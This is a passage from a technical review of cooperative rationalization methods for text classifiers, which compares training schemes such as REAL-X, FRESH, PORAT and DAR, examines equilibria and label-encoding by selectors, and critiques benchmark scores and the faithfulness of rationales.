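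The incentive reverses if the full-text predictor reads the rationale. Suppose training freezes that predictor, so that it can't learn the code, and adds w times its loss on the rationale to the shared loss. If it handles a missing sentence sensibly, it gives a match on sentence 1 a probability of 0.9 and a match on sentence 2 a probability of 0.7. The total loss is then 0.425 + 0.700w bits for the code and 0.469 + 0.469w bits for the honest selection, so the honest selection has the lower loss whenever w is above 0.19.

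The predictor may still misjudge honest rationales, because its training doesn't determine how it handles blanks. For example, it might treat a missing sentence as a neutral remark or as a complaint.

### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, gives the predictor practice with missing words. It trains the two players on different masks:

- The predictor maximises E[log f(Y | R∘X)], where R keeps or drops each feature with equal probability, whatever the text says.
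- The selector maximises E[log f(Y | M∘X)] minus a penalty for each selected feature, where M is its own mask.

The predictor never trains on the selector's choices. Its best strategy, even when the selector changes, is to give the true label probabilities for whatever features it receives. Jethani and colleagues found that training the predictor first and the selector afterwards works about as well as training both at once.

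For the two-sentence reviews, a well-trained predictor of this kind takes each sentence's tone at face value. The selector's expected losses, in bits, are then:

| Review | Show sentence 1 | Show sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tones agree (66%) | 0.296 | 0.570 |
| Tones disagree (34%) | 0.805 | 1.485 |

Sentence 1 is the better choice in both kinds of review. Always showing it gives a loss of 0.469 bits, compared with 0.700 for the code that switches to sentence 2 when the tones disagree. The code worked in the original game only because the predictor had learned to reverse the tone of sentence 2, and nothing leads this predictor to do that. Always showing sentence 2 gives a loss of 0.881 bits, so the pair can't get stuck there either.

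The trap disappears because the loss is linear in the selector's probabilities when the predictor is fixed, and any local minimum of a linear function is also a global one. Only the ordinary difficulties of training a neural network remain.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with a control, BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and gradient estimator but trains the predictor on the selector's masks. On handwritten digits, BASE-X reached 92.8% accuracy and REAL-X 93.8% with their own predictors. With the independent evaluator EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 56.9% for BASE-X and 86.7% for REAL-X. This test favors REAL-X, because EVAL-X trains on the same random masks as REAL-X's predictor. Two radiologists provided a more independent check by ranking the explanations for fifty chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, the best of the other three methods.

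On the synthetic data where one feature decides which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, which the jointly trained methods often left out. A predictor trained on random masks can't infer from the selection which features matter, so the selector has to include the deciding feature. But on one of the three datasets, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X.

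A tight limit on length brings encoding back, as in the three-bit example and in REAL-X's selections from the pictures of cats and dogs.

Random masks are also hard to use on text. A random half of a 150-word review almost always contains between 55 and 95 words, and the chance of fifteen or fewer is below 1 in 10²⁴. The predictor therefore gets no training on selections as short as a typical rationale. Shorter random masks would be more realistic but would mostly miss the relevant words, as in Liu and colleagues' failed attempt to train a predictor on random words. Random masks work best on inputs such as pictures of digits, where even a random selection usually contains some evidence.

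### Ending joint training

Pipelines go further and separate the two stages completely. FRESH, by Jain and colleagues, trains a classifier on full texts, scores each word by its influence on that classifier, and keeps the highest-scoring words as the rationale. A new predictor then learns from those rationales alone. Because the second stage can't influence the first, training is no longer a cooperative game, and the two stages can't lock each other into poor choices.

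This works well on the two-sentence reviews because sentence 1 shifts the full-text prediction more than sentence 2 does, whether or not the tones agree, so the pipeline always selects it. But the pipeline gives up the feedback of joint training. If the influence scores are poor, the final predictor has a high loss and nothing corrects the selection. The predictor can also exploit any accidental pattern in the masks, such as the one Jacovi and Goldberg's mask test detected in FRESH.

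Storek and colleagues describe a supervised version, in which people mark the rationales in the training data and each network trains separately. Its accuracy approaches that of an unrestricted model, but few applications have such annotations.

Brinner and Zarrieß keep a single stage but never train the classifier on rationales. One model reads the complete text and outputs a prediction and a mask for each class. A second pass through the same model checks whether the masked text still leads to the right class and whether the remaining words no longer do. This check trains only the masks, so the model has no direct way to learn a code for classifying masked texts. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that this also avoids interlocking.

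This design gives up RNP's main guarantee, that words outside the rationale can't change the prediction, because the model predicts from the whole text. The rationale again explains a separate decision, and its quality depends on how well the model handles partly blanked text, which it never trained on.

### A selector that stops exploring

Zhao and colleagues return to joint training with a method called PORAT, which interrupts it at intervals. They describe the pair in the terms of actor-critic learning, a branch of reinforcement learning. An actor chooses actions, a critic estimates how good a situation is, and the actor learns from the difference. Here the selector is the actor and the predictor is the critic. The selector's gradient is

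∇J = E[ ∇ log π(Z|X) · A(X, Z) ],  with A = Q − V

where Q is the value of choosing the rationale Z, V is the critic's estimate for the current state, and A is the advantage, the amount by which the choice beats the estimate. If the advantage is zero for every rationale, so is the gradient, and the selector stops changing.

Zhao and colleagues write the critic's estimate as V = V\* − ε, where V\* is the correct value and ε is the error. In their first theorem, they state that if ε isn't zero, the selector no longer tends to explore new rationales, because the advantage vanishes everywhere.

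The theorem is too strong, as the two-sentence reviews show. Suppose the selector picks each sentence half the time, and the predictor is right about sentence 2 but gives a match on sentence 1 a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Its loss on sentence 1 is then 0.522 bits, which is 0.053 too high. The average loss over both sentences is 0.702 bits, so choosing sentence 1 still has an advantage of 0.180 bits, and the gradient moves the selector towards it. Exploration therefore continues despite the critic's error. An error of the same size on every rationale would do no harm, because the differences between their losses would stay the same.

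An error is harmful when it makes the better rationale look worse. In the earlier inferior equilibrium, for example, the predictor's error on sentence 1 meant that switching to that sentence had an advantage of −0.734 bits. The selector's gradient shrinks in such a case because the selector almost never draws sentence 1 any more, and when it does, the result lowers the probability of drawing it again.

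The paper's toy table fits this reading better than it fits the theorem. The right rationale has a true loss of 1, but the predictor assigns it 10,000. A collapsed rationale, meaning an uninformative one that still leads to correct predictions, has a true loss of 8,500, but the predictor assigns it 1. Zhao and colleagues calculate an advantage close to zero in every row by comparing two successive estimates for the same rationale, but the selector chooses between rows. Moving from the collapsed rationale to the right one would raise the assigned loss from 1 to 10,000, which illustrates interlocking well.

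So their diagnosis is broadly right for inferior equilibria, where the predictor blocks the selector by misjudging unfamiliar rationales. It doesn't apply when a shortcut or code has the highest payoff.

### Freezing each player in turn

PORAT's remedy adds three updates to ordinary training:

1. Freeze the selector and update the predictor.
2. Freeze the predictor and update the selector.
3. Update both together.

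In the paper's equations this happens once every N steps. The printed algorithm repeats it on every example.

This could not free a pair from an inferior equilibrium if each player moved to its exact best response. In the payoff table, when a pair has settled on sentence 2, each player is already making its best response to the other, so freezing either one changes nothing. A joint gradient step doesn't help either, because the equilibrium is strict and therefore a local optimum.

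Zhao and colleagues reason that a better route exists. One of their lemmas points to two intermediate states, a good selector with a bad predictor and a bad selector with a good predictor. These are the mismatched cells in the payoff table, with payoffs of −10 and −20. A path through them leads to the better equilibrium, but its first step sharply lowers the payoff, and every update in PORAT is meant to raise it.

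They also argue that freezing sets V to zero, so the advantage A equals Q and is nonzero. But in policy-gradient methods V is only a baseline. It doesn't depend on which rationale the selector draws, so removing it makes the gradient estimates noisier without changing the expected gradient. A nonzero advantage can also be negative, as it is for the better sentence in a locked pair. PORAT also trains its selector with Gumbel-softmax, which doesn't use an advantage, so the actor-critic equations are more an analogy for its training than a description of it.

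The schedule makes more sense for pairs that haven't fully settled. A real selector still draws its masks at random, so some reviews in each batch may reach the predictor with sentence 1 selected. While the selector is frozen, the predictor can learn from those reviews without changing what gets selected. If the predictor can tell the sentences apart, it needs to improve only modestly before the selector switches. In the earlier example, the selector switched once the predictor gave a match on sentence 1 a probability of 0.56. In the second update, the predictor is frozen and the selector adjusts to it. Alternation could plausibly keep a pair from settling into a poor equilibrium this way. It would work better with long predictor phases than with single updates, and it fails once the selector has stopped drawing the better sentence.

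### What the ablations can settle

PORAT builds on AGR for the correlated beer reviews and apparently on DR for the cleaned beer reviews and the hotel reviews. AGR is an earlier method by several of the same researchers that guides the selector with an additional agent. The fair comparison is therefore with AGR and DR rather than plain RNP. The paper reports F1 gains of 0.6 to 3.0 points over DR, but it doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

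The best evidence for PORAT comes from the test in which the predictor first trains on first sentences alone. On palate, DR's F1 fell from 68.2% after 10 epochs of this training to 66.5% after 15 and 61.0% after 20, while PORAT's barely changed, at 68.3%, 68.2% and 67.1%. The extra updates PORAT gives the predictor may be enough to explain this apparent escape from a bad start. DR's predictor learns slowly by design, so it is slow to pick up errors but also slow to correct them.

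Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the schedule to find out which ones matter. On palate in the correlated reviews, AGR alone had an F1 of 53.5%. Intervening on the predictor alone raised it to 58.0%, and the full schedule raised it to 61.6%. On the other two benchmarks, they didn't find the same benefit from intervening on the predictor alone. They suggest that which part helps depends on the difficulty and distribution of the data.

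A second ablation used synthetic graphs with a misleading feature of adjustable strength, and an existing graph method, DIR, as the starting point. Averages over nine settings were as follows:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| DIR | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| DIR with PORAT | 29.7 ± 1.9 |
| Without the predictor's intervention | 27.9 ± 2.4 |
| Without the selector's intervention | 27.8 ± 2.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that both interventions are necessary. Each one alone did slightly worse than no intervention, which is surprising if each is supposed to restore the selector's incentive to explore. But each setting had three random seeds and the differences are smaller than the spread, so the table is weak evidence either way.

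Several ordinary effects could contribute to the gains. The printed algorithm updates each network three times per example, rather than once as in ordinary training. If each update draws a new mask, the predictor also trains on more varied selections of words from the same review. More varied selections alone improved rationales in the experiment that replaced selected words with others. Alternating updates also lets each network adjust to the latest version of the other.

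Performance changed little when N ranged from 1 to 10, and again from 20 to 200, which complicates all of these explanations, including the paper's. If rare interventions help as much as constant ones, extra updates can't account for the whole gain. But it is also hard to see why an occasional freeze would keep the players out of a trap when almost all of their training is ordinary joint training.

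A control with the same number of updates and mask draws, but no freezing, would separate these effects. The prediction loss would be even more informative, because if PORAT moves pairs from an inferior equilibrium to a better one, its final loss must be lower than that of the method it starts from. The paper reports accuracy instead, and on the six tasks where it compares PORAT with DR, accuracy rose in three and fell in three.

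## What comparisons between the methods show

Better training should free a selector and predictor stuck in an inferior equilibrium, but it should achieve little when the payoff itself is faulty because a code or a shortcut has the highest payoff. Among published comparisons, tests built around one known fault mostly fit these predictions, but scores on ordinary reviews are much harder to interpret.

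### Recovery from a badly trained predictor

The most direct test of whether a method can escape an inferior equilibrium starts by training the predictor on opening sentences alone. After 20 epochs of this, RNP and A2R both failed completely on the palate aspect, but later methods recovered. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these methods, DAR, which trains an extra predictor on full texts and freezes it. The selector then minimises the sum of the two predictors' losses on the rationale.

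The table combines DAR's results with those that Zhao and colleagues report for the other methods. Every column except the last gives rationale F1 in percent.

| Method | Aroma, normal start | Aroma, 20 skewed epochs | Palate, normal start | Palate, 20 skewed epochs | Palate accuracy, 20 skewed epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 73.4 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 52.9 | 83.1 |
| DAR | 74.4 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 59.8 | 82.6 |
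| DR | 77.2 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 85.0 |
| PORAT | 78.0 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 85.7 |

On aroma, the bad start makes little difference to any of the four methods. On palate, FR loses 14.1 points, DAR 6.8, DR 5.0 and PORAT 1.9. FR may lose the most because its two players share an encoder, so the skewed training also affects the network that selects the words.

DAR's score on palate hardly depends on how long the skewed training lasts. It is 60.0% after 10 epochs, 60.1% after 15 and 59.8% after 20. The game explains this well. In the invented reviews where sentence 2 matches the label only 30% of the time, a predictor trained only on sentence 2 has a loss of 0.881 bits on that sentence and 1 bit on sentence 1, so the selector stays with sentence 2. A frozen predictor that handles both sentences well adds a loss of 0.881 bits for sentence 2 but only 0.469 for sentence 1. The total is then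 1.762 bits for sentence 2 and 1.469 for sentence 1, so the selector switches to sentence 1.

This works only if the predictor lacks training. If it has learned a rule that is wrong for sentence 1, with a loss of 1.615 bits, switching raises the total loss to 2.084 bits, so the selector and predictor stay stuck.

The large gap between these four methods and the earlier two is harder to interpret because the RNP and A2R scores come from experiments in which the selector picks one whole sentence, while the later methods pick words. A selector that picks words can move gradually towards the right sentence, but one that picks sentences has to switch in a single step. Word-level RNP trained from the same bad start would be the right control, especially for DR, which differs from RNP only in its learning rates.

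### Starting with a code, or with a shortcut in the data

In a companion test, the selector first learns to signal the label by keeping or dropping the review's first word. FR mostly gave up this code, and so did DAR. With the strongest code, which started at 75.5% accuracy, Liu and colleagues report these results on palate:

| Method | Accuracy | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 87.6% | 8.8% |
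| DAR | 78.6% | 49.7% |

Choosing between these models by accuracy would mean picking the wrong one. When the predictor had the bad start instead, RNP's accuracy on palate fell to 75.6%, from 83.8% with a normal start. With the code, accuracy was slightly higher than the 85.2% that Zhao and colleagues list for RNP with a normal start. Both results are as expected, though they come from different experiments, because an inferior equilibrium should lower accuracy and a good code should not.

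Zhao and colleagues also added DR's unequal learning rates to DIR, the graph method from their own ablation, and tested the combination on graphs with a misleading feature, or shortcut. The average score fell from 28.5 to 28.2, and scores fell in six of the nine settings. This is what we would expect if the payoff is at fault. PORAT's average on the same graphs is higher, but the difference is within the spread between runs, so it is not strong evidence against this explanation.

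The uncleaned beer reviews, where ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, fit less well. InvRat, which changes the payoff to exclude shortcuts, beats RNP on appearance and palate at every length in Zhao and colleagues' table. But FR, which has no defence against shortcuts, beats InvRat in all nine comparisons. Either InvRat's weak incentive has little effect in training, or many selector-predictor pairs trained on these reviews are stuck. The comparison may also be unfair, because InvRat's scores probably come from an earlier paper. The table gives no accuracy for InvRat and lists its selected share as exactly 10, 20 or 30%.

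### Results on the usual benchmarks

The rationale F1 scores below, in percent, are a selection from Zhao and colleagues. G-RAT is a recent method that uses an additional module to guide the selector.

| Task | RNP | Best other method | PORAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned beer, palate, about 10% selected | 24.0 | 55.1 (AGR) | 63.2 |
| Uncleaned beer, palate, about 20% selected | 27.8 | 53.5 (AGR) | 61.6 |
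| Uncleaned beer, appearance, about 20% selected | 42.0 | 85.8 (AGR) | 86.3 |
| Cleaned beer, appearance | 73.2 | 84.0 (G-RAT) | 84.2 |
| Cleaned beer, aroma | 64.9 | 77.2 (DR) | 78.0 |
| Cleaned beer, palate | 61.5 | 67.0 (FR) | 69.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 57.6 (G-RAT) | 57.8 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.5 (DR) | 48.2 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 41.6 (DR) | 42.2 |

PORAT's largest gain is 8.1 points, which occurs at two lengths on uncleaned palate reviews. It leads by 0.5 to 3.3 points in the other seven comparisons on uncleaned reviews, and by 0.2 to 2.0 on the cleaned and hotel reviews. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points for A2R's F1 on beer reviews, so a lead of 0.2 points is no reason to prefer one method to another.

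The palate gain is probably real, because PORAT selected slightly fewer words than AGR at the shorter length and did so with higher precision. The accuracy results make it less clear what kind of failure PORAT corrected. Accuracy should rise when the selector and predictor leave an inferior equilibrium, and it did rise from 86.2% to 88.0% at the shorter length, but it fell from 87.0% to 86.7% at the longer one.

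Differences in selection length can also determine which method scores higher. On uncleaned appearance reviews at "about 10%", PORAT has an F1 of 68.0%, and MCD, a method designed to exclude shortcuts, has 63.9%. But PORAT selected 13.9% of the words and MCD selected 9.5%. People marked 18.5%, so even a perfect selection of MCD's length could not have an F1 above 68%. MCD's precision was 94.2%, against PORAT's 79.1%. Linear interpolation between MCD's results at 9.5% and 20% gives an F1 of about 72% at PORAT's length, so MCD may well be the better method here.

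DAR does not appear in these comparisons. It scored 48.4% on hotel service against PORAT's 48.2%, and 71.7% against PORAT's 70.2% on cleaned appearance reviews with short rationales. Liu and colleagues tuned and tested DAR with a single random seed, so its leads are no more reliable than PORAT's.

### One baseline, many scores

Every paper compares its method with RNP, but RNP's own reported score varies by more than most of the improvements over it. For beer appearance with about 10% of the words selected, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 23.6% for RNP, while Liu and colleagues report 48.8% in their experiments with A2I. Zhao and colleagues also report 56.2% in a separate table of short rationales.

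The 23.6% is for the uncleaned reviews, which have 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative training examples for appearance, while the other two scores are for the much smaller, balanced cleaned set. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because FR scored 52.6% on the uncleaned reviews and 50.8% on the cleaned ones with rationales of almost the same length. The 23.6% is also listed without RNP's accuracy, so it was probably copied from an older experiment with different settings.

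The 56.2% comes from the paper that introduced CAR, where the rationales were slightly longer, at 11.9% of the text. Length has a large effect on scores when rationales are this short. In the A2I experiments, RNP's F1 rose from 48.8% to 72.1% when the selected share doubled.

Papers also calculate F1 in different ways. For most methods, the reported score is the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, the scores are several points lower than that, as happens when F1 is calculated for each review and then averaged. The difference affects DAR's headline result, a gain of 8.6 points over A2R on palate. Calculating both from average precision and recall gives:

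| Aspect | A2R, as reported | A2R, recalculated | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 72.9 | 77.4 | 79.8 |
| Aroma | 70.0 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Palate | 58.0 | 62.5 | 66.6 |

The gain on palate shrinks to 4.1 points, and A2R scores slightly higher on aroma. A2R has an advantage here because it selects whole sentences, and people marked the beer reviews by sentence.

Researchers also differ in how they choose which training run to report. For DAR, Liu and colleagues used the run with the best validation accuracy. For the baselines they trained themselves, they used the run with the best F1 on the test set, to make up for possibly poor tuning. This favours the baselines, but other papers may copy the scores without the explanation. Zhao and colleagues' tables contain the same figures for A2R and DMR. A reader can't safely rank methods by combining results from several papers, and even a single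 table may mix new results with copied ones.

### What accuracy leaves out

On all three hotel tasks, RNP is more accurate than PORAT but has a much lower rationale F1. On the location task, RNP has an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of 47.1%, while PORAT has an accuracy of 94.0% and an F1 of 57.8%. The annotated set has only 200 hotel reviews per task, so if the accuracies were measured on that set, the 3.5-point difference is seven reviews. Liu and colleagues conclude from their own results that prediction performance is not a good measure of these models.

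A more informative check, which needs no marked words, is to give the trained predictor the full review. A predictor that has learned what praise and criticism mean should still be able to classify the review, while one that has learned a code may fail. Liu and colleagues did this with RNP on hotel reviews. For service, the predictor correctly classified only 1% of the positive reviews, and for cleanliness it classified every review as negative, although it did well in both cases when given only the selected words. For location, it correctly classified 66.4% of the positive reviews.

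Another experiment compared five versions of RNP, each trained with a different combination of learning rate, batch size and network size. On hotel service, the versions that did better on full texts also had better rationales.

Length can't be the whole reason a predictor trained on short fragments fails on full reviews, which are ten times as long. DAR's predictor also trains only on fragments, and it classifies full texts well in most cases. But testing a predictor on full reviews can't detect a shortcut, because if the predictor relies on praise for a beer's colour, that praise is also in the full review.

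### What human-marked words leave out

Rationale F1 measures how well the selected words match those that people marked as convincing. These may differ from the words the label depends on in the data, or the words the model used. The score also depends on how people marked the text. In the beer reviews, they marked whole sentences, so a selector that picks only the decisive word loses recall for leaving out the neutral words around it. In the film reviews, they marked many phrases, each of which would be enough to identify the label.

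Brinner and Zarrieß had a similar problem with another version of the film reviews, where the test annotations are more extensive than the training annotations. A model trained on marked words learned to select spans that were too short. It matched the test spans less well than their own method, which was not trained on any marked words.

They also measured how much the models depend on the selected words. Their comprehensiveness score is the average drop in the probability of the correct label when the highest-scoring words are removed. They retrained the older methods with BERT on film reviews and on INAS, a set of abstracts from invasion biology labelled with the hypotheses they address. The F1 scores below, in percent, are for selections the same length as the human-marked words.

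| Method | Films: F1 | Films: comprehensiveness | INAS: F1 | INAS: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 31.2 | 0.238 | 22.2 | 0.191 |
| RNP | 50.8 | 0.210 | 27.0 | 0.367 |
| Three-player game | 46.5 | 0.354 | 28.6 | 0.472 |
| CAR | 37.6 | – | 28.0 | – |
| A2R | 48.6 | 0.320 | 26.4 | 0.338 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's method | 54.4 | 0.851 | 41.6 | 0.697 |

On the film reviews, plain RNP's rationales match human ones better than those of any of its three successors. On INAS, all four methods score close to random. These results fit other evidence that theoretical guarantees do not ensure better rationales. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, the three-player game scores below RNP on beer appearance, with an F1 of 68.2% against 72.8%, and differs by less than a point on aroma and palate. In the paper that introduced CAR, CAR scored far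 below RNP on aroma.

The three-player game compares better with RNP on comprehensiveness, scoring higher on both datasets, so the change to the payoff improved roughly what it was designed to improve. On beer reviews, a selector that picks a single sentence may have had few ways to encode the label in its choice, which would leave the extra player little to correct.

The last row is harder to compare with the others because Brinner and Zarrieß's classifier trains on full texts, while the other classifiers train on rationales, so removing words affects them differently. It is clearer that a method's rank depends on the measure. RNP's selections on the film reviews are fairly close to what people marked, yet removing the selected words affects its predictions less than removing random words affects an ordinary classifier.

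### Larger networks and language models

Most results in this field come from small recurrent networks. Larger pretrained networks have often done worse. When Liu and colleagues used BERT encoders in RNP, its accuracy on beer appearance was 92.1%, but its rationale F1 was only 20.5%. Picking the same share of words at random would give an F1 of about 17%.

Encoding is a natural explanation, since stronger networks are better at sending and recognising small signals. DAR's result supports this. With the same encoders, its accuracy was 89.9%, slightly lower than RNP's, but its F1 was 72.8%. However, DAR's frozen predictor also supplies a stable training signal from the start, which might help even if no encoding occurs. Liu and colleagues say the difficulty with pretrained models remains unexplained, and DAR did better with small recurrent networks, reaching an F1 of 79.8%.

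Other methods recover much less. With BERT encoders and about 10% of the words selected, Liu and colleagues raised FR's F1 on appearance from 26.4% to 33.6% by adding the A2I attacker. The same combination scored 57.7% with recurrent networks. Zhao and colleagues used PORAT to raise MCD's F1 on hotel location from 15.5% to 17.4% with a very small version of BERT.

BERT sometimes does better than a recurrent network. On film reviews, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports 32.2% for RNP with BERT and 24.1% for a recurrent version, though A2R reached 34.9% without BERT.

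Two papers compare their methods with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, in its version with 8 billion parameters. The model either received a few examples in its prompt or trained further on the task, and then had to quote the words that supported its answer. The two papers disagree considerably about its F1 on the hotel reviews:

| Task | PORAT | Prompted, PORAT paper | Fine-tuned, PORAT paper | Prompted, A2I paper | Fine-tuned, A2I paper |
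|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 57.8 | 42.8 | 34.0 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| Service | 48.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Cleanliness | 42.2 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 41.1 | 39.9 |

PORAT wins easily in the PORAT paper's comparison, but by the A2I paper's figures, the fine-tuned language model beats it on service by five points. The PORAT paper's fine-tuning seems to have gone badly, since it lowered the model's accuracy on location from 95.9% to 84.8%. In the A2I experiments, the fine-tuned model often failed to state a class, and the prompted one sometimes added commentary, which the researchers removed with another language model.

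Length complicates this comparison too, because Llama had no limit on how much it could quote. On beer appearance, the fine-tuned model had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 46.2%, which implies that it quoted about 10% of the text. Its F1 of 60.2% was slightly higher than either A2I version's at that length. The A2I versions scored clearly higher on aroma and palate.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and was small even then. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results don't show how well a current model would pick out the right words. Better quotations would still lack RNP's guarantee of exclusion, because a language model processes the entire review before it answers and may rely on words it doesn't quote.

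### Is the selector itself a black box?

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a good rationale doesn't make the model interpretable. Its example starts with a black-box classifier that reads a whole review and decides on a label. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the label is "positive", or the three most negative if it is "negative", and a second classifier predicts the label from those words. A single network can learn to imitate the first classifier and the selector together. The result is an ordinary rationalization model with sensible-looking rationales, even though a black box still makes the decision.

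They argue that a complement predictor doesn't solve this. The selector can pass on all the relevant words, which satisfies the complement predictor, and add a signal that the predictor uses instead. They conclude that a person who doesn't understand how the selector chooses has no more reason to trust its rationale than to trust a black box's prediction. They compare the rationale to the internal summary that an image classifier computes just before its final layer, which nobody accepts as an explanation on its own.

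The comparison goes too far, because a person can read a rationale and, for a fixed mask, the unselected words can't affect the prediction. An image classifier's internal summary has neither advantage. But the objection to the selector is sound, even when the selected words have a clear sentiment. In a review that mixes praise and criticism, the imagined selector picks the criticism only if the black box has already classified the review as negative. This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, so at least some models of this kind are detectable.

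Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained two models on single sentences from film reviews, one with policy gradient and one with the continuous variables of Bastings and colleagues. They then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection changed in 22.6% of these cases for the policy-gradient model and in 33.5% for the continuous-variable model. More than 70% of the changes there affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

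In a small user study, graduate students with machine-learning experience saw ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. They then chose which of two possible selections the model had made. They were right in 45 of 80 cases, where guessing would average 40.

These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the argument does. Some replacements changed the meaning, such as "volume" to "mass" in a remark about a presenter's speed and volume, and others made a sentence ungrammatical, such as "has" to "have". A changed selection can therefore be reasonable. People still judged the sentiment unchanged in 91 of 100 replacements. For the model with continuous variables, any weight above zero counted as a selection, so a tiny change in weight could count as a different rationale. Also, 80 answers are too few to distinguish guessing from a true success rate of, say, 65%.

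Later papers offer partial replies. Liu and colleagues treat the criticism as further evidence that selectors can create associations between meaningless patterns and labels, which their attacker is designed to remove. This deals with added signals but not with the selector that picks three strongly negative words, because those words are real evidence for the label. Liu and colleagues could answer that their rationales are meant to explain how labels depend on texts, not how a particular model reasons. On that view, how the selector found the words matters less if they determine the label. This defence is reasonable for studying the data, but not for checking a model's decision about a patient.

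*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* acknowledges the general criticism of black-box selectors and suggests that A2R's attention weights make its selector more interpretable. The weights show which sentences the selector scores highly, but not why.

Brinner and Zarrieß don't discuss Zheng and colleagues, but their design avoids part of the problem. Their classifier decides from the whole text, so no selector can make the decision and pass it on. However, the masks still come from a large neural network, and users have no more insight into how it produces them.
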